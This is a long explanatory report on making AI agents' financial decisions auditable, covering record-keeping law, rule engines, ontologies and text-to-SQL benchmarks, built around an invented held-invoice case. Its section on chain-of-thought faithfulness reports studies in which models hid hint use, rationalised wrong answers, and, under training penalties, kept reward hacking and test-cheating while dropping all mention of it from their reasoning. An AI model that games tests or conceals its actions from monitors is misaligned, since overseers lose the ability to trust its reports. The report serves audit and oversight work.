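The most exact requirements predate language models and apply regardless of the software a firm uses. Under Rule 17a-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a brokerage firm must make a memorandum of each customer order, including its terms, when the firm received it and who entered or accepted it. The rule covers orders "whether executed or unexecuted", along with any modification or cancellation. A firm whose agent places trades must therefore record even the orders that never went through. No comparable rule requires the invoice log to include the rejected payment.

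Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep these memoranda and its business communications for three years, and its main ledgers for six. If the firm keeps them electronically, it must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a complete time-stamped history of every change and deletion, from which an examiner can recreate the original. Neither option requires the hash chains or digital signatures at the top of Nian and colleagues' integrity scale.

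Drug and medical device makers have stricter rules on signatures. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records that other FDA rules require. Each signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. A signature must belong to one individual, so a shared service account could not sign. Part 11 also requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when operators create, change or delete an entry, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. The FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail clause, but the underlying record rules remain binding.

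A name missing from an invoice approval is usually just a weakness in the company's controls, but the same omission in the release of a batch of medicine would be a violation in itself.

Under the international standard ISA 230, auditors of company accounts must keep a file that enables "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The US standard AS 1215 also requires that this outsider be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. US auditors must keep the file for seven years. Once it is closed, they may add papers if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they may not remove any. An auditor's spoken explanation is not adequate support on its own.

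These standards bind auditors, not the companies they audit, but they affect an invoice agent indirectly. An auditor testing the approval rule will pick some payments and ask for evidence that two people were involved, and the name of a service account doesn't show that. US audit standards also treat evidence from an independent outside source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, which supports checking the agent's log against the bank's statement.

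The outsider test requires a file that a person can follow, which Nian and colleagues' five conditions do not. For the 5% limit, a company could pass the test by adding one readable line beside the machine log: "version 7, ceiling €47,250, invoice €48,000, hold".

### The duties and the five conditions

The table compares these rules with the five conditions of auditability. A dash means the provisions described here contain no specific requirement for that condition.

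| Rule | What happened | In what context | Did it comply | Who was responsible | Is the evidence trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | events relevant to risk and monitoring | — | — | people who verified a match, for biometric identification only | — |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | how the decision used the person's data | — | principles actually applied | — | — |
| Regulation B | application and information used | — | specific reasons for refusal | — | — |
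| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | terms and times of each order | changes, cancellations, unexecuted orders | — | who entered or accepted the order | storage nobody can overwrite, or a full history of changes |
| FDA Part 11 | each creation, change or deletion | earlier entries stay visible | — | named signer and meaning of the signature | secure, time-stamped trail |
| AS 1215 | procedures, evidence and results | significant findings and how the auditor dealt with them | basis for the conclusions | who did and who reviewed the work | no removals after the file closes |

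The last two columns are mostly empty for the rules on AI and automated decisions but filled in for the older record rules. The compliance column is weak for a different reason. A duty to give reasons implies that the company knows which rule it applied, but no rule in the table expressly requires an agent's log to name the version of an internal policy. A company could comply with every rule in the table that applies to it and still be unable to tell the run on version 7 from the run on the draft.

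Solozobov argues that companies often discover after a failure that their governance system complies formally but cannot reconstruct what happened or why. He compares four kinds of decision system and concludes that a deterministic rule engine can supply all the evidence his framework needs, while a classical machine-learning system can supply very little. The framework itself breaks down for agents, because their decisions spread over many steps, evidence is scattered across systems and responsibility becomes ambiguous. His comparison is analytical and doesn't measure how often companies are unable to reconstruct a failure, but it suggests why rules written for a single system with one output fit agents poorly.

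### A supplier's invoice and a refused loan

Suppose a consumer asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's agent finds that debt payments would take 42% of the applicant's income, applies a limit of 40% and recommends refusal. A loan officer then signs the refusal. The case and its figures are invented.

If the bank is in the EU and puts the agent into service after the AI Act's start date, the agent is high-risk under the Act. The bank must then keep the agent's logs, tell the applicant that it uses such a system, and explain the agent's role on request. If the officer approves the recommendation without reviewing it, the applicant can also argue that the decision was in effect automated and demand an explanation under the GDPR. An American bank would have to give the applicant specific reasons and keep the file for 25 months.

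None of these requirements applies to the held invoice. The AI Act does not list accounts payable as high-risk, and Regulation B deals with credit. The GDPR protects people, not companies, though it would apply to a supplier who is a sole trader and it covers the names of the requester and the approver. The supplier may have a claim under its contract, but none of these laws entitles it to an explanation.

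Tax and accounting law do apply. The EU's VAT Directive requires a business to ensure that an invoice is authentic and unaltered, which it can do through controls that create "a reliable audit trail" between the invoice and the goods or services supplied. Each country sets its own retention period, and Germany's is eight years, so a business may still hold the invoice many years after the agent's trace is gone. If the company's shares trade in the United States, securities law also requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. That duty applies to the second person's approval whether a clerk or an agent prepared the payment.

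The loan applicant's right to reasons also helps people catch the agent's errors. If the bank raised its limit from 40% to 45% last month and the agent used the old figure, a truthful explanation will mention 40%, and the applicant, a consumer adviser or a bank employee may notice the mistake. A supplier whose €47,000 invoice is stuck because an agent used the draft policy may receive only the word "hold". The company therefore needs its own checks more in accounts payable, where the law gives outsiders less help in finding errors.

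### Whether any rule requires an ontology or the model's reasoning

These rules specify what a company must record or be able to explain, and the company chooses the technology. None of them requires an ontology, a knowledge graph or a semantic layer. A small lender could comply with Regulation B using paper files.

The closest examples concern a company's data in general. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in its 2013 principles on risk data (BCBS 239), asks the largest banks for integrated data taxonomies, with single identifiers or consistent naming for customers and accounts. A bank may still keep several data models if it reconciles them automatically. EU law also requires listed companies to tag the figures in their consolidated annual accounts with terms from an official taxonomy. Lawmakers have therefore imposed a shared formal vocabulary on published accounts, but not on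 the steps behind a payment.

A bank that stores its debt limit as a dated rule with a version number can look up the limit that applied in March. It can also do this with a limit written only in a policy document, if it archives each version and logs which one the agent read. The law accepts either method, so the argument for structured knowledge has to rest on cost and reliability.

The rules also do not require a company to keep the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Article 12 refers to "events" and doesn't mention reasoning, and FINRA's suggestion covers prompts and outputs. But storing the text can create duties. Regulation B's retention rule covers any recorded information that the lender used to evaluate an application, which may well include the reasoning text. In the EU, an applicant who asks for a copy of their personal data may be entitled to any of that data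 in the reasoning text. A lender that keeps the text should therefore be prepared for applicants and courts to read it.

### Full logging and data minimisation

To assess a loan application, an agent may read payslips, bank statements and an email that mentions an illness. A trace that stores the input and output of every tool call can copy the same details several times. The GDPR limits the personal data a company may process to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and the company may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

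Companies can reply that the law sometimes requires them to keep the record. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, and the right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. But a minimum retention period for some records doesn't permit a company to keep everything indefinitely. The legal requirement is a good reason to keep an invoice under tax law, but a poor one to store the full text of an applicant's emails in case an engineer finds them useful.

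A more convincing reply is that an audit doesn't need a full log, since neither the 5% limit nor the approval rule depends on the supplier's correspondence. On this view, logging everything suggests that nobody decided what the log was for. If a company lists its rules and the fields each one requires, that list also provides much of the justification for what it stores.

However, a company has to know the questions in advance, and discrimination is a hard case. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank's agent refused applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with similar finances. The bank normally has no reason to hold data on ethnicity, so a properly minimised record may not contain enough to answer the question. The European Parliament and Council partly addressed this in 2026 by allowing deployers as well as providers to process such sensitive data, in exceptional cases,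 to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the conditions include strict necessity, considering synthetic or less sensitive data first, access controls and timely deletion, and the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

Tamper-evident logs also create a technical conflict, because deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing the personal data elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the log. The company can then delete the payslip on schedule without breaking the chain. However, anyone who has the fingerprint of a bare salary figure can recover the salary by trying every plausible amount. The usual remedy is to mix a secret random value into each fingerprint and destroy that value along with the data.

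This protects the applicant's privacy but weakens the evidence. After the deletion, a reviewer can confirm that the agent used some document at that step, but not what the document contained. If the applicant later produces a copy of the payslip, the reviewer can't check whether it matches. The company therefore has to set the deletion date according to how long someone may need to check the decision. Regulation B requires an American consumer lender to keep the information behind a refusal for at least 25 months, even if the rest of the trace can be deleted much sooner.

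## Why an agent's own explanation is not an audit record

A reviewer is likely to want the text that a model writes before it acts, known as its reasoning or chain of thought, because it is in ordinary prose and seems to explain why the agent did what it did. The law seldom requires a company to keep this text. It may also not show which version of a policy the agent used, since the agent can give the same true reason for holding the €48,000 invoice whether it used version 7 or the draft.

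### Faithful, plausible and valid explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what produced the result. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". According to the paper, an explanation can fall short by including something that played no part in the result or by leaving out something that did.

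An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. A *justification* gives reasons that support the decision, and it is equally valid whoever offers it.

Suppose the agent holds the €48,000 invoice after calculating the ceiling from draft version 8. The explanation "Held because the amount is above €46,350, the ceiling in draft version 8" is faithful and exposes the mistake. "Held because this supplier tends to overbill" is plausible, but nothing in the run supports it. "Held because version 7 is in force and caps the invoice at €47,250" is a sound justification, but it would be just as sound if the agent had decided at random.

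Whether a reviewer needs a justification or a faithful explanation depends on the rule. For the 5% limit, a justification is enough because the reviewer can check it without trusting the agent. The instruction to work from the version in force is about how the agent worked, so only a faithful explanation would help. The EU court's demand for the principles "actually" applied to a customer's data also calls for a faithful explanation.

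*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more exact account. It treats a run as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, and calls the reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer along the path P → C → A. There are three tests:

- The text is *sufficient* if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer.
- It is *complete* if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
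- It is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer.

The justification citing version 7 would pass the first test, since anyone who read it would predict "hold". It would fail the second because it leaves out the draft. The paper relies on the third test to separate real reasoning from rationalisation, because a model can take its answer straight from the prompt and still write text that fits the answer perfectly. Some of the paper's measurements involve blocking the model's attention to the prompt or to the reasoning, which a company normally can't do if it rents its model as an online service.

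### The argument against relying on the text

The argument has three factual premises: an agent's explanation can omit what mattered, the model can write it after settling on an answer, and training can change it without a matching change in behaviour. If all three are true, a run on version 7 and a run on the draft can produce the same explanation, and a reviewer who has only that explanation cannot tell the runs apart.

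The best-known evidence that models' explanations omit what influenced them is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 exam-style questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. A switch to the hinted answer suggested that the hint had influenced the model, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For hints that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

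Both models are now old, and a planted hint in an exam question is an artificial case. But an agent with three versions of a policy in its prompt is in a similar position, since one version may determine the result without being mentioned in the explanation. Newer training methods have helped somewhat. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That study tested only one kind of hint.

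Information can also be lost between the model's reasoning and the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight models. A company that logs only the final message may therefore miss an admission that appears in the reasoning.

The second premise is about timing. In another part of its study, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for picking a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models picked that answer in more than 99% of trials but mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time in most settings. Often they wrote an argument for why the wrong answer was right, but that argument cannot be what led them to it.

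A model can also keep writing after it has in effect decided on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". They used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity while it is still writing. On easy recall questions, the probes predicted the answer long before it was apparent from the text. Using the probes to stop the model early cut the text by up to 80% on these questions, and by 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

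Reading an agent's explanation more carefully doesn't show whether the agent relied on it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a chain of reasoning with no errors may be a rationalisation, and proposes testing this by changing the middle step. For example, two models might both rewrite (3 + 4) × 2 as 7 × 2 and answer 14. If an experimenter changes the written step to 9 × 2, a model that relies on its text will answer 18, while one that skips the text will still answer 14.

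*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injected errors into models' reasoning in a similar way. It observed models bypassing the written steps, and found that the effect of those steps on the answer depends on how difficult the task is. This is a problem for accounts payable, where a routine decision can be as simple as comparing €48,000 with €47,250. The written reasoning behind such decisions, which make up most of the volume, may be the least informative.

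Explanations requested later are weaker still. An agent asked in September why it held an invoice in March has no memory of the March run. It writes a new explanation from whatever log the company supplies, so the explanation cannot add evidence beyond what the log contains.

The most striking figures for the third premise come from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with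 hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a similar run at Google, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs at one company cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

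Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on coding tasks. The model cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

A company that buys access to a model usually cannot check whether the developer applied such pressure, on purpose or by mistake. The company may also create the pressure itself by fine-tuning an agent on examples whose explanations its compliance staff approved. The agent may then learn more quickly to write explanations that staff will approve than to follow the policy.

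### What reasoning text is good for

All three premises are about what can happen, so they show only that the text isn't sufficient evidence on its own. There is good evidence that it still helps reviewers find problems. In the same OpenAI research, automated monitors looked for cases where a model ended its tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

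That is a big gain for a detector, but it came from a model that had not yet learned to hide anything, and the cheating took some planning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two other groups that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model may have to write out its reasoning to work out how to get round a test, but it can read the wrong policy without writing anything about it.

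Google's figures also give some reason for optimism, because the model still mentioned 63.6% of its hacks at the end of the accidental run. A reviewer who read the model's text would have found most of the hacks but could not have used it to estimate the total.

Reviewers should therefore give more weight to reasoning text that reveals an error than to text that describes correct work. "Version 8 is the newest file, so I will use its limit" is an excellent lead, because a model has little reason to write it unless something like that happened, and the reviewer can check the retrieval log. A paragraph describing the correct use of version 7 is much weaker evidence. Keeping reasoning text to help investigators is sensible, provided that the company also keeps the tool calls, versions and approvals.

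### Testing reliance by changing the record

A reviewer can test more directly whether an agent relied on a record by removing or altering the record, running the agent again and checking whether the result changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a version of this test for chains of thought. The tester changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on both the original and the altered case matches what the reasoning implies.

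Suppose the agent held the €48,000 invoice and cited version 7, and its prompt also contained the draft. The reviewer reruns the case on a copy of the system that cannot make payments. A second employee's approval is already on file, so only the overrun matters.

| Change before the rerun | Result if the agent relies on version 7 | Result if the agent relies on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| none | hold | hold |
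| version 7 limit from 5% to 4% (ceiling €46,800) | hold | hold |
| version 7 limit from 5% to 8% (ceiling €48,600) | release | hold |
| draft limit from 3% to 8% (ceiling €48,600) | hold | release |
| invoice reduced to €47,000 | release | hold |

Changing the limit to 4% is useless because the invoice exceeds the limit either way. The reviewer has to raise the limit above 6.7%, the size of the overrun, to learn anything. Deleting version 7 is also a poor choice here because the agent might turn to the draft and hold, find version 6 and release, or stop and ask for help, and the reviewer would have trouble interpreting any of these.

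A single rerun is weak evidence because models' outputs vary. If an agent holds this invoice 80% of the time whatever the policy files contain, two runs will give different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A reviewer who changed the policy between those runs could wrongly conclude that the agent had relied on it. More reruns reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. If 20 reruns after a change all give the original result, the true chance of a different result could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

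Redundant sources cause errors in the other direction. If the supplier's contract also contains the 5% limit, the agent may read both documents and still hold the invoice after the reviewer edits version 7. It would be wrong to conclude from this that version 7 played no part. The reviewer could alter both documents together, which works if someone knows where all the copies are. If five documents contain the limit, the reviewer has 31 combinations to alter, and each needs its own set of reruns.

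An edit can also change the result by making two documents conflict. An agent that finds 8% in the policy and 5% in the contract may hold the invoice, whichever document it relied on in the original run.

The test's most serious limit for an audit is that it can only examine a current agent, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model that made the decision being audited. Even a perfect reconstruction only shows what the agent tends to do in that situation. The test is useful for checking before deployment whether an agent's citations generally reflect the information it used, and for comparing possible causes after a failure. It cannot replace a log entry that records the version the agent used.

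### Explaining a logged derivation

The alternative is to have a rule engine, a program that applies written rules to stored facts, make the decision instead of the model. The engine derives the result and logs each step, and the model only rewrites the log as readable prose. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024) built such a system for financial data in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning*. The team included researchers at the Bank of Italy, and the system runs on Vadalog, a rule engine that several of them helped to develop.

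One of their examples is about who controls a company. Company A owns 56% of B, and B owns 62% of C. The example uses three rules. A company controls the shares it owns directly. If it controls another company, it also controls the shares that company owns. A company controls another if the shares it controls add up to more than half of that company's shares. The engine applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts, and stores a graph linking each derived fact to the facts and rule used to derive it.

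When a user asks how A controls C, the explanation takes four steps:

1. The language model identifies the fact in question, "A controls C".
2. Software walks back through the graph from that fact to the original shareholdings.
3. A fixed template turns each step into a sentence of the form "Since …, then …", using a glossary that gives the wording for each kind of fact.
4. The model rewrites the sentences so that they are easier to read.

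For the invoice, the third step might produce: "Since version 7 is in force and permits 5%, and the order is for €45,000, then the ceiling is €47,250. Since the invoice is for €48,000 and €48,000 is higher than €47,250, then the invoice is on hold." This explanation is faithful by construction because it describes the derivation that produced the result. But this is true only if the payment system acts on the engine's output. If the agent can make its own decision and consult the engine afterwards, the derivation is only a justification added after the decision.

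### The errors that remain

The last step, in which the model rewrites the template text, can drop details that the earlier steps supplied. In Baldazzi and colleagues' example, the template text compares both shareholdings with the 50% threshold. The model's version keeps the comparison for C but drops the one for B, stating only that A's ownership of 56% "translates to its control over B". A reader could take this to mean that any direct stake brings control. Baldazzi and colleagues call the rewritten report highly accurate but give no error rates.

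In *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization*, Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo (2026) had a small open model, Mistral 3 24B, explain a logic solver's output on Sudoku puzzles. In one method, templates turned each fact into a sentence, and the model then summarised those sentences. In the other, the model received the raw facts with a description of what each type meant. Seven experts in answer set programming compared 15 sets of explanations without knowing which method had produced each explanation.

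| Experts' judgement | Templates first | Raw facts with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| logically correct | 92% | 82% |
| unclear | 6% | 11% |
| incorrect | 2% | 7% |
| supported by the solver's facts | 79% | 73% |

Templates helped, but the experts still judged that the facts did not fully support about a fifth of the explanations. They agreed only moderately on that question, and a stronger model would probably do better. In a separate test on requests to a shop assistant, models given raw facts without descriptions often left out critical values. For the invoice, a model might leave out the €47,250 ceiling.

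A company can avoid these errors by keeping the template text as the record and offering the model's version as a reading aid. It can also leave the model out. Colombo and Ceri (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, analyse a set of business rules in advance to find the finite set of patterns that derivations from them can follow, and prepare fluent text for each pattern. They tried this on rules from the Bank of Italy. They report that the resulting explanations are comparable in quality to a model's and, unlike a model's, are guaranteed to be correct and complete.

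That guarantee covers the match between the explanation and the derivation, but the rules themselves may be wrong. Baldazzi and colleagues' paper contains an example in its treatment of a European Central Bank rule on "close links" between companies. The paper's prose puts the threshold at "at least 20%" ownership, but its formal rule requires more than 20%. The engine would miss a link based on a stake of exactly 20%, and any explanation generated from its log would reproduce the error. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger (2025) acknowledge that financial rules need careful configuration and tuning to the field before they are correct.

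The facts may be wrong too. If a model reads the PDF and enters €46,000 instead of €48,000, the engine will release the invoice as within its ceiling, and the derivation will be valid. Or the model may misidentify the fact a user is asking about and return an accurate explanation of why a different invoice is on hold. A reviewer can detect both errors by comparing the log with the original invoice and the user's question, if the company has kept them.

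Some decisions also can't be reduced to rules. If the policy requires a consultant's fee to be "reasonable", someone has to judge whether it is, and a company may give that job to a model. The engine then receives "fee is reasonable" as an input and derives the payment from it. The log would show that the model made this finding and that the payment depended on it, but the only explanation for the finding would be the model's own.

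## Schemas and ontologies: fixing what the agent's terms mean

A logged derivation can still be wrong if it uses a term in the wrong sense. For example, an agent that compares the invoice after tax with the order before tax finds an overrun of 28% instead of 6.7%. A database will run either calculation without an error, because both use valid euro amounts.

Schemas and ontologies settle such meanings in advance. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL (the standard database query language), a model with a semantic layer only has to match a phrase to a governed set of business concepts, from which software can build the query. Without that layer, the model has to translate the phrase straight into a query over raw tables.

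### From a request to a typed query

*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), from Beihang University and the Shanghai company Omaha AIGC, describes a system that uses an ontology at every stage. The ontology contains business entities and relationships, definitions of metrics (calculated measures, such as an overrun), and mappings from all of these to database tables and columns. Each entry records its supporting sources and whether a separate model call has confirmed the entry against them.

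For the invented invoice, a process of this kind could run as follows:

1. The model matches the words of the request to defined concepts. A clerk asks how far the invoice is over its order, and the model links this to the metric "order overrun". If the request could mean two different metrics, the system asks which one. If no definition fits, it declines to answer.
2. Software restricts what the model can use. In the design that *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes, the model can choose only from identifiers that the system's tools return. It cannot name a table, a column or a join, which is the link between two tables.
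3. The model writes a typed plan, which lists the metric, the invoice and the version of the definition. The type of each amount includes its tax basis, so €48,000 is "euros before tax" and not just a number.
4. A checker compares the plan with the ontology. It rejects a plan that subtracts a figure before tax from a figure after tax, although the same subtraction would be valid SQL.
5. Software compiles the plan into SQL by fixed rules and runs it.
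6. The system stores the request, plan, definitions, SQL, time and result together.

The compiled query might look like this:

```
SELECT (i.net_amount - o.net_amount) / o.net_amount
FROM invoices i JOIN orders o ON o.order_id = i.order_id
WHERE i.invoice_id = 'INV-1'
```

It returns 0.0667. A model writing its own SQL could easily use a column called "total_amount" for the invoice and get 0.28. Both figures lead to "hold" here, but an agent that always made this mistake would hold any invoice against this order above €39,375 net, 12.5% less than the company agreed to pay. The opposite mistake, comparing the invoice before tax with the order after tax (€54,000), costs more because the invoice appears to be 11% under the order and the agent clears it.

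The model can still choose the wrong metric at the first step, but a wrong choice from a short list is easier to spot in the plan than a wrong column is in a page of SQL.

### What rerunning the query can show

Six months later, a reviewer can rerun the stored query on the data as it stood at the time, if the company kept a snapshot or the earlier versions of each row. If the query returns 0.0667 again, the logged figure is consistent with the query and the records. Otherwise, either the data or the log has changed.

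Rerunning a faulty query gives the same result, so the reviewer also has to compare the query with the definition. Even a query that returns the correct number may be wrong. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) checked queries against explicit business definitions. Of 144 pairings of a query with a definition, 104 did not conform, but 43 of those still returned the right value on the current data. This could easily happen with invoices. If a supplier charges no tax, the amounts before and after tax are equal, so a query that uses the wrong column still gives the right overrun.

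The reviewer can expose the fault with a made-up invoice that matches its order exactly and carries 20% tax. The correct query returns zero, and the faulty one returns 20%.

It is important to rerun the query rather than the agent, because the agent may not reproduce its earlier results. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, repeating the analysis with an unchanged ontology failed to reproduce 7 of 29 results that had been correct the first time.

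### The 2023 insurance benchmark and where it stands now

Much of the interest in using ontologies to answer database questions goes back to *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023). Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob all worked at data.world, whose software ran the tests. They took 13 of the 199 tables in a standard insurance data model and wrote 43 questions. GPT-4 answered each question in two ways, by writing SQL from the table definitions and by writing a knowledge graph query from an ontology. The company's software translated the knowledge graph query into SQL using a mapping written in advance. An answer counted as correct if its data matched the result of an expert's query.

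| Questions | Tables needed | Direct SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple reporting | up to 4 | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| metrics and calculations | up to 4 | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| simple reporting | more than 4 | 0% | 35.7% |
| metrics and calculations | more than 4 | 0% | 38.7% |
| all | | 16.7% | 54.2% |

The knowledge-graph side of the comparison had more information as well as a different format. The ontology defined the business terms, and the mapping already specified how the tables fit together. This probably accounts for much of the gap on questions that needed many tables. A company that builds an ontology gets both advantages, though, so the result is still relevant to deciding whether to build one.

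In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the questions with newer models, 20 times each. They work at dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer they tested. Three of the questions need joins that this layer cannot express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*.

| Questions | Method | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
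| 8 within the layer's scope | direct SQL | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| | semantic layer | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 outside it | direct SQL | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% |
| | semantic layer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| all 11 | direct SQL | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| | semantic layer | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

Direct SQL roughly doubled its score in under three years, and the overall gap between it and the semantic layer shrank from 28 points to 8. The semantic layer returns an error message when a question is outside its scope, whereas a model writing SQL tends to return a plausible wrong number when it fails. Ganz and Perigaud then added three tables to the data, each joining several existing ones, so that the layer covered every question. The layer then scored 98.2% with Claude and 100% with GPT, while direct SQL scored 90.0% and 84.1% on the same data.

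The compiler guarantees the joins and sums for the metric the model picks, but the model can pick the wrong one, so Ganz and Perigaud overstate when they write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". In their preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87% of the in-scope questions correctly through the layer.

We can no longer use these 11 questions to compare good systems. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a competing product.

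### Definitions as advice and definitions in a compiler

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) explains the difference between defining a term in query-building software and defining it in a model's prompt. In the software, a person turns the definition into an executable metric in advance, for the questions somebody anticipated. When the prompt contains a written description instead, the model has to turn it into code for each query, which lets it attempt any question.

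Written definitions make models much more accurate. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested three models on 99 questions about a retail database, with and without a 4-kilobyte document of definitions. The document raised accuracy from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%, though the models still got almost a third of the questions wrong. One line in it explained that the stock table holds daily snapshots. Without that line, models often added the snapshots together and reported about a thousand times the real stock.

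Pan and colleagues compared two ways of using the same ontology on 606 requests about World Bank development data and US air-quality measurements. When the model only read the ontology as context, it handled 51.4% of requests correctly, and about half of the results it returned were wrong with no sign of an error. When the system also used the ontology to form and check plans and compile queries, accuracy rose to 95.9% and these silent errors fell to 5.5%.

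About a quarter of the requests were ambiguous or impossible to answer from the data, so the right response was to ask for clarification or decline. A system that answered every request could therefore score at most about 75%, which partly explains why the best competing method reached only 55.0%. This ceiling explains less of the gap between the two uses of the ontology, because the model that only read the ontology did decline some requests. The team built the test itself, so an outside replication would be valuable.

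When a model only reads the ontology, the notation can also affect its answers. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues gave models the same teaching ontology about pizza in four notations. Depending on the notation, one model's answers were between 39.7% and 55.2% similar to the reference answers. Definitions that are compiled, rather than only read by the model, avoid this problem.

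*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of written business knowledge. It contains 1,066 questions from real user logs in five areas, including finance, treasury and human resources. Experts wrote the correct SQL for each question, along with short snippets of the relevant business rules and a longer document of the kind a company might have. In 96% of cases, the question and the schema were not enough to write the query. A typical question asks for revenue growth between two fiscal years for the top ten products, which depends on internal rules about fiscal years, products and revenue.

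| Information supplied | Best of eight systems, all questions | Same system, 212-question sample | Human experts, same sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| question and schema | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| plus the document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| plus the snippets instead | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the best system in every row. Applying the right rule seems to be harder than finding it, although Liao and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to finding it in a long document. Their documents average only about 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the area, and providing the exact snippets raised the agent's score by less than six points, while nearly doubling the experts' score.

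All eight systems date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do much better. The benchmark also didn't test an ontology or a compiler. It does show that a company cannot assume an agent will apply a definition correctly just because the definition was in the prompt.

### An ontology of roles, concepts and handoffs

In the invoice case, the agent has to know what counts as an overrun, who may approve a payment and who receives the case next. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, divide this knowledge into three layers. The role layer covers how people in a job make decisions, which measures they watch and what they may approve. The domain layer holds an industry's concepts, metrics and regulations. The interaction layer holds handoffs, approval chains and escalation routes.

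The software turns the relevant parts of the ontology into text and adds them to the agent's prompt. If the text exceeds the limit (2,000 tokens by default), the software cuts the interaction layer first. That layer contains the approval chains, so an audit record should include the text the model received, not just a reference to the ontology.

Tuan and Sanyal tested the system on 50 tasks in five industries. They ran each task three times under each of four conditions on each of three models, for 1,800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model tested, also graded every answer, including its own. The table gives its average scores out of 1. The "paragraphs" condition used ordinary prose taken from the same ontology files.

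| Industry | No business context | Paragraphs | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | .66 | .94 | .77 |
| Insurance | .71 | .78 | .79 |
| Healthcare | .63 | .92 | .81 |
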